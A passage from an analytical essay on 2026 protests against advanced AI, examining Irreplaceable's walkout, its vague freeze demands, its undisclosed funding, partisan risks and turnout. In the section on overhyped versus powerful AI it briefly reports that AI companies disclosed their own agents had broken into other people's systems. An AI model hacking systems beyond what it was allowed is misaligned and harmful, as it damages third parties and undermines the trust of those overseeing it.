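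A longer list of demands for San Francisco that day covered AI capabilities, data centres, jobs, schools and the military. Agence France-Presse described one rally with one demand, and it isn't clear whether a second group marched with the list or the same crowd had two sets of demands. Either way, the demands would be hard to combine, because a treaty could ban superintelligence without changing anything in schools, and protesters who cared about schools would then have to decide whether to keep marching.

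### What the walkout asked for

The most ambitious attempt at a broad coalition came from Irreplaceable, an American organisation that launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of climate groups. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* starts with anger about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and children, and aims to turn it into a movement that can win federal legislation. Its home page slogan is "A say. A stake. A slowdown." The say is over where and how companies use AI, the stake is in the economy, and the slowdown means preventing AI systems that pose existential risks.

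On 20 October Irreplaceable held a National Walkout to Freeze AI. The walkout began with 18 partner organisations and later listed 22, including the Sunrise Movement (a youth climate group), National Nurses United, Public Citizen (a consumer group), Gen-Z for Change, and Food & Water Watch, which leads the call for a moratorium on data centre construction. Stop the AI Race also joined.

The slogan was "Freeze AI Now", but reporters described the full demand differently. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* reported that organisers wanted an immediate freeze on AI development until the public had a voice in how companies develop and deploy it, and that they also called for an economic stake and safeguards against catastrophic risks. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reported the public voice, economic stake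 and safeguards as conditions for ending the pause.

Under the first version, the freeze could end once the public had a say, even if AI was still unsafe. Under the second, companies would have to wait until they had shared the profits, even if AI was perfectly safe. Neither version specifies how to tell when the public has enough of a say. That vagueness probably helped recruit partners, since the nurses and the climate groups could each imagine an ending they liked. But it would cause difficulty if a company announced a public consultation and a profit-sharing fund, and some of the partners wanted to accept.

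Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* gives the reasons in one sentence, a refusal to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. Almost any partner group could find its own cause in that list.

Irreplaceable quotes people in the AI industry, rather than nurses or climate activists, on the danger of extinction. Five of the seven quotations on its page come from current or former employees or leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks AI "might kill everyone" and wants to slow down. Irreplaceable adds that the same companies are already destroying jobs and damaging the climate.

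This partly answers the charge that extinction warnings are marketing, because Irreplaceable attaches them to a demand that would cost the companies a great deal. But some of the people it quotes want much less than a freeze. Amodei proposed that companies slow down through cooperation and government regulation, according to The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*. Irreplaceable's home page also claims that technology executives "openly admit they're building a doomsday machine" and don't care as long as the money keeps coming. The quotations from Amodei and Sam Altman roughly support the claim that executives admit the danger, but they count against the claim that executives don't care.

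The warnings also don't fit the timetable. Irreplaceable plans to build a coalition in 2027, make AI an election issue in 2028 and have binding rules in place by 1 January 2030. A supporter who believes Coxon's warning about the end of the decade might reasonably ask why the rules would come so late.

In November, Irreplaceable's education fund, Public Citizen and two other groups tried a faster route by asking a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*. Their complaint cites insiders' warnings and the recent hacking incidents as evidence that the companies are knowingly creating a public nuisance. One of the plaintiffs, Heat Initiative, is mainly worried about children, and its chief executive talked about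 chatbots pushing them towards suicide. The order they sought against new models wouldn't withdraw those chatbots, but she also objected to the companies building systems they admit they may be unable to control.

Irreplaceable's model is the nuclear freeze campaign, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. According to the walkout page, Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink", but neither government adopted the freeze, and they signed the treaty that removed their intermediate-range missiles only in 1987. The nuclear campaigners also had a simpler demand, that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with no requirement to agree on an economic programme before the freeze could end.

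### Fifty places, several demands

Organisers adapted the walkout to local concerns. John Henry Williams led a rally outside the Public Utilities Commission in downtown Denver and called for a freeze on AI, then explained that he wanted a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" on data centres. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that the student organiser at the Colorado School of Mines mentioned classmates cheating with AI, climate justice and the job prospects of computer engineers. The Florida A&M students focused on AI surveillance.

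In Boston, one organiser kept to the national demand for a freeze until there were stronger safety measures and public oversight. But Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) also quoted the president of the state's teachers' association, who demanded "educators, not ed-tech" and "Schools, not screens". A school district could meet the teachers' demands by cancelling a software contract. Protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters wanted a freeze and better regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

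FOX 5 DC blurred the demand further with a headline about a freeze on data centre development, although the organisers wanted a freeze on AI development. The mistake was easy to make, since Food & Water Watch was a partner and many Americans already knew about the fight over data centres. A politician who read only the headline might think that restricting construction permits would satisfy the students.

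Each partner brings its own members and local fight, which is how Irreplaceable could reach so many places within two months of launching. The main weakness of a coalition built on a long list of grievances is that those members have mostly agreed only to the grievance they came with. If a governor offered Denver a moratorium on data centre construction, Williams would have good reason to celebrate, but Stop the AI Race would be no closer to a pause on training.

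Turnout is hard to judge because there was no national count. UA.News' *В более чем 50 городах США прошли протесты против развития ИИ*, citing France 24, reported protests in more than 50 cities. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students joined the walkout at SUNY Purchase, a college in New York state. If 50 sites drew 50 people each, the total would be 2,500, which would be large for an AI protest but very small compared with the crowd in Central Park.

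### Who organised the organisers

Irreplaceable names no donors. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile article, reported that Irreplaceable was paying organisers $2,000 a week and had hoped for walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Irreplaceable shares a strategist, Jeremy Ornstein, with the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship had described Irreplaceable as originating from the Center. Protos quoted a sceptic who called the campaign astroturfing, meaning that its sponsors had disguised it as spontaneous.

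Paying organisers isn't evidence of that by itself, since unions often do it, and the computing students in Colorado worried about finding work without any donor's prompting. But an organisation that objects to a handful of rich people deciding the future of AI ought to tell its supporters whether rich donors are funding the walkout, and who they are. That would also be an easy way to answer the sceptics.

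The Center for AI Safety had already produced another group, Humans First, whose conservative members oppose data centres, as The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) reported. In April 2026 Humans First stopped organising across party lines to focus on conservatives, and announced that its progressive staff would form their own organisation. The Dossier, which regards the whole network as a front for effective altruists, called this "rebranding into two organizations". Irreplaceable launched four months later and may be the progressive organisation, though the timing doesn't prove it.

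Separate organisations let each audience hear about AI from people it already trusts. Amy Kremer can tell conservatives that the billionaires who threw Trump off social media now want to build dangerous AI, while Irreplaceable can recruit through the Women's March. Supporters of one group don't have to stand next to supporters of the other or listen to their speeches, so Hazelden's complaint about London wouldn't arise.

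However, the supporters haven't agreed on anything with each other. Humans First rejects a national moratorium on data centre construction, while Food & Water Watch, one of Irreplaceable's partners, has spent a year campaigning for one. The two audiences could lobby against each other over the same bill. Separate messages may also make supporters suspicious if they learn from a hostile journalist, rather than from the campaign, that the messages have a common origin. A small number of staff and funders hold this arrangement together, but they can't make the members of either group vote for a compromise.

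### Party loyalties

Partisanship is a danger for the other coalitions too. The American Conservative reported that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September. The same week, Trump called AI risk a "HOAX" pushed by revolutionaries. A Republican who joins an AI protest now has to disagree with the president as well as the AI companies.

Irreplaceable's partners include Schools Drop ICE, a group that opposes the immigration agency's presence in schools, and it collects donations through ActBlue, a platform for Democrats and progressive causes. These choices probably help it recruit students, but they would put off many of the people at Kremer's protests. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in America and that AI campaigners must avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

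Protesters at the March rally were excited to have Sanders on their side, but Understanding AI noted that his allies and AI safety advocates sometimes back rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary that month, a political fund led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger Sanders had endorsed.

A short demand has the best chance of keeping support from both parties. A Republican and a democratic socialist could both ask each company to pause if all the others do, without discussing immigration or taxes. A longer list of demands is more likely to include something that one party has already taken a position on.

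### Powerful or overhyped

People who think AI is overhyped can march with people who think it could take over the world, since both groups distrust the companies. But they are likely to disagree about what would count as winning. The skeptics could hope that investors will lose interest, and would see a treaty with China as free advertising for the companies. People who fear a takeover can't rely on a stock market crash, because a government could pay for the next model.

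Fight for the Future, a digital rights organization, tried to address both groups in September. The title of its statement, *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), sums up its argument. A person can think Amodei is self-interested and still worry about what his company is building. This argument leaves out only those who think the danger is invented, and their position became harder to defend after the companies disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into other people's systems.

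Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer he expected people who misunderstand the technology, for example its water use, to overwhelm any alliance with the wider anti-AI movement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replied that experts underestimate the public. She thought the climate movement had survived its many disagreements because its members shared the goal of slowing and reversing global warming, and she suggested that AI groups meet regularly to look for a shared goal of their own.

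"Slow down" may not work as that goal, because AI campaigners have no equivalent of the temperature record that climate campaigners can use to judge whether they are succeeding. They would have to choose a measure. If they chose the computing power used in training, people who fear extinction would be fairly satisfied, but the illustrators would gain very little.

### Did broader demands bring bigger crowds?

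PauseAI UK marched through London again in November 2026, and this time press reports named it as the organiser. All the marchers Yeni Şafak quoted talked about extinction or loss of control. One, a 33-year-old called Chris, twice admitted that the idea sounded like science fiction before explaining how AI might kill everyone. He also thought cyber security mattered, but treated it as a separate concern.

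The crowds at these events give little support to the idea that broader demands attract more people:

| Event in 2026 | Main demand | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | Slow down; chief executives to support a pause | 300 at the peak |
| San Francisco, 21 March | Companies to pause if the others do | 200 |
| San Francisco, 11 July | The same | About 350 |
| United States, 20 October | Freeze AI until the public has a say, with a stake and safeguards | Over 50 cities, no national count |
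| San Francisco, 14 November | US-China treaty to ban superintelligence | About 150 |
| London, November | Pause advanced AI | From "hundreds" to about 1,000 |

In London, the march with the narrower message was larger, perhaps three times as large. But it followed a summer of AI hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation, which would probably have increased turnout at a joint march too. In San Francisco, the November treaty rally drew fewer than half as many people as the July march, even though the news had become more frightening in between. The July march had a wider alliance behind it, and a treaty may appeal to fewer people, but the November rally was also one of about 20 planned for different cities.

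Head counts also don't measure how much each person is willing to do. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester who has put her studies on hold because she believes AI could cause extinction within two years. She now volunteers with PauseAI and helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. A campaign may get more from one volunteer like her than from dozens of people who come to a single march. She also told Huck that she cries about the threat a few times a week. Organisers who recruit people by warning of extinction have some responsibility for how those people cope.
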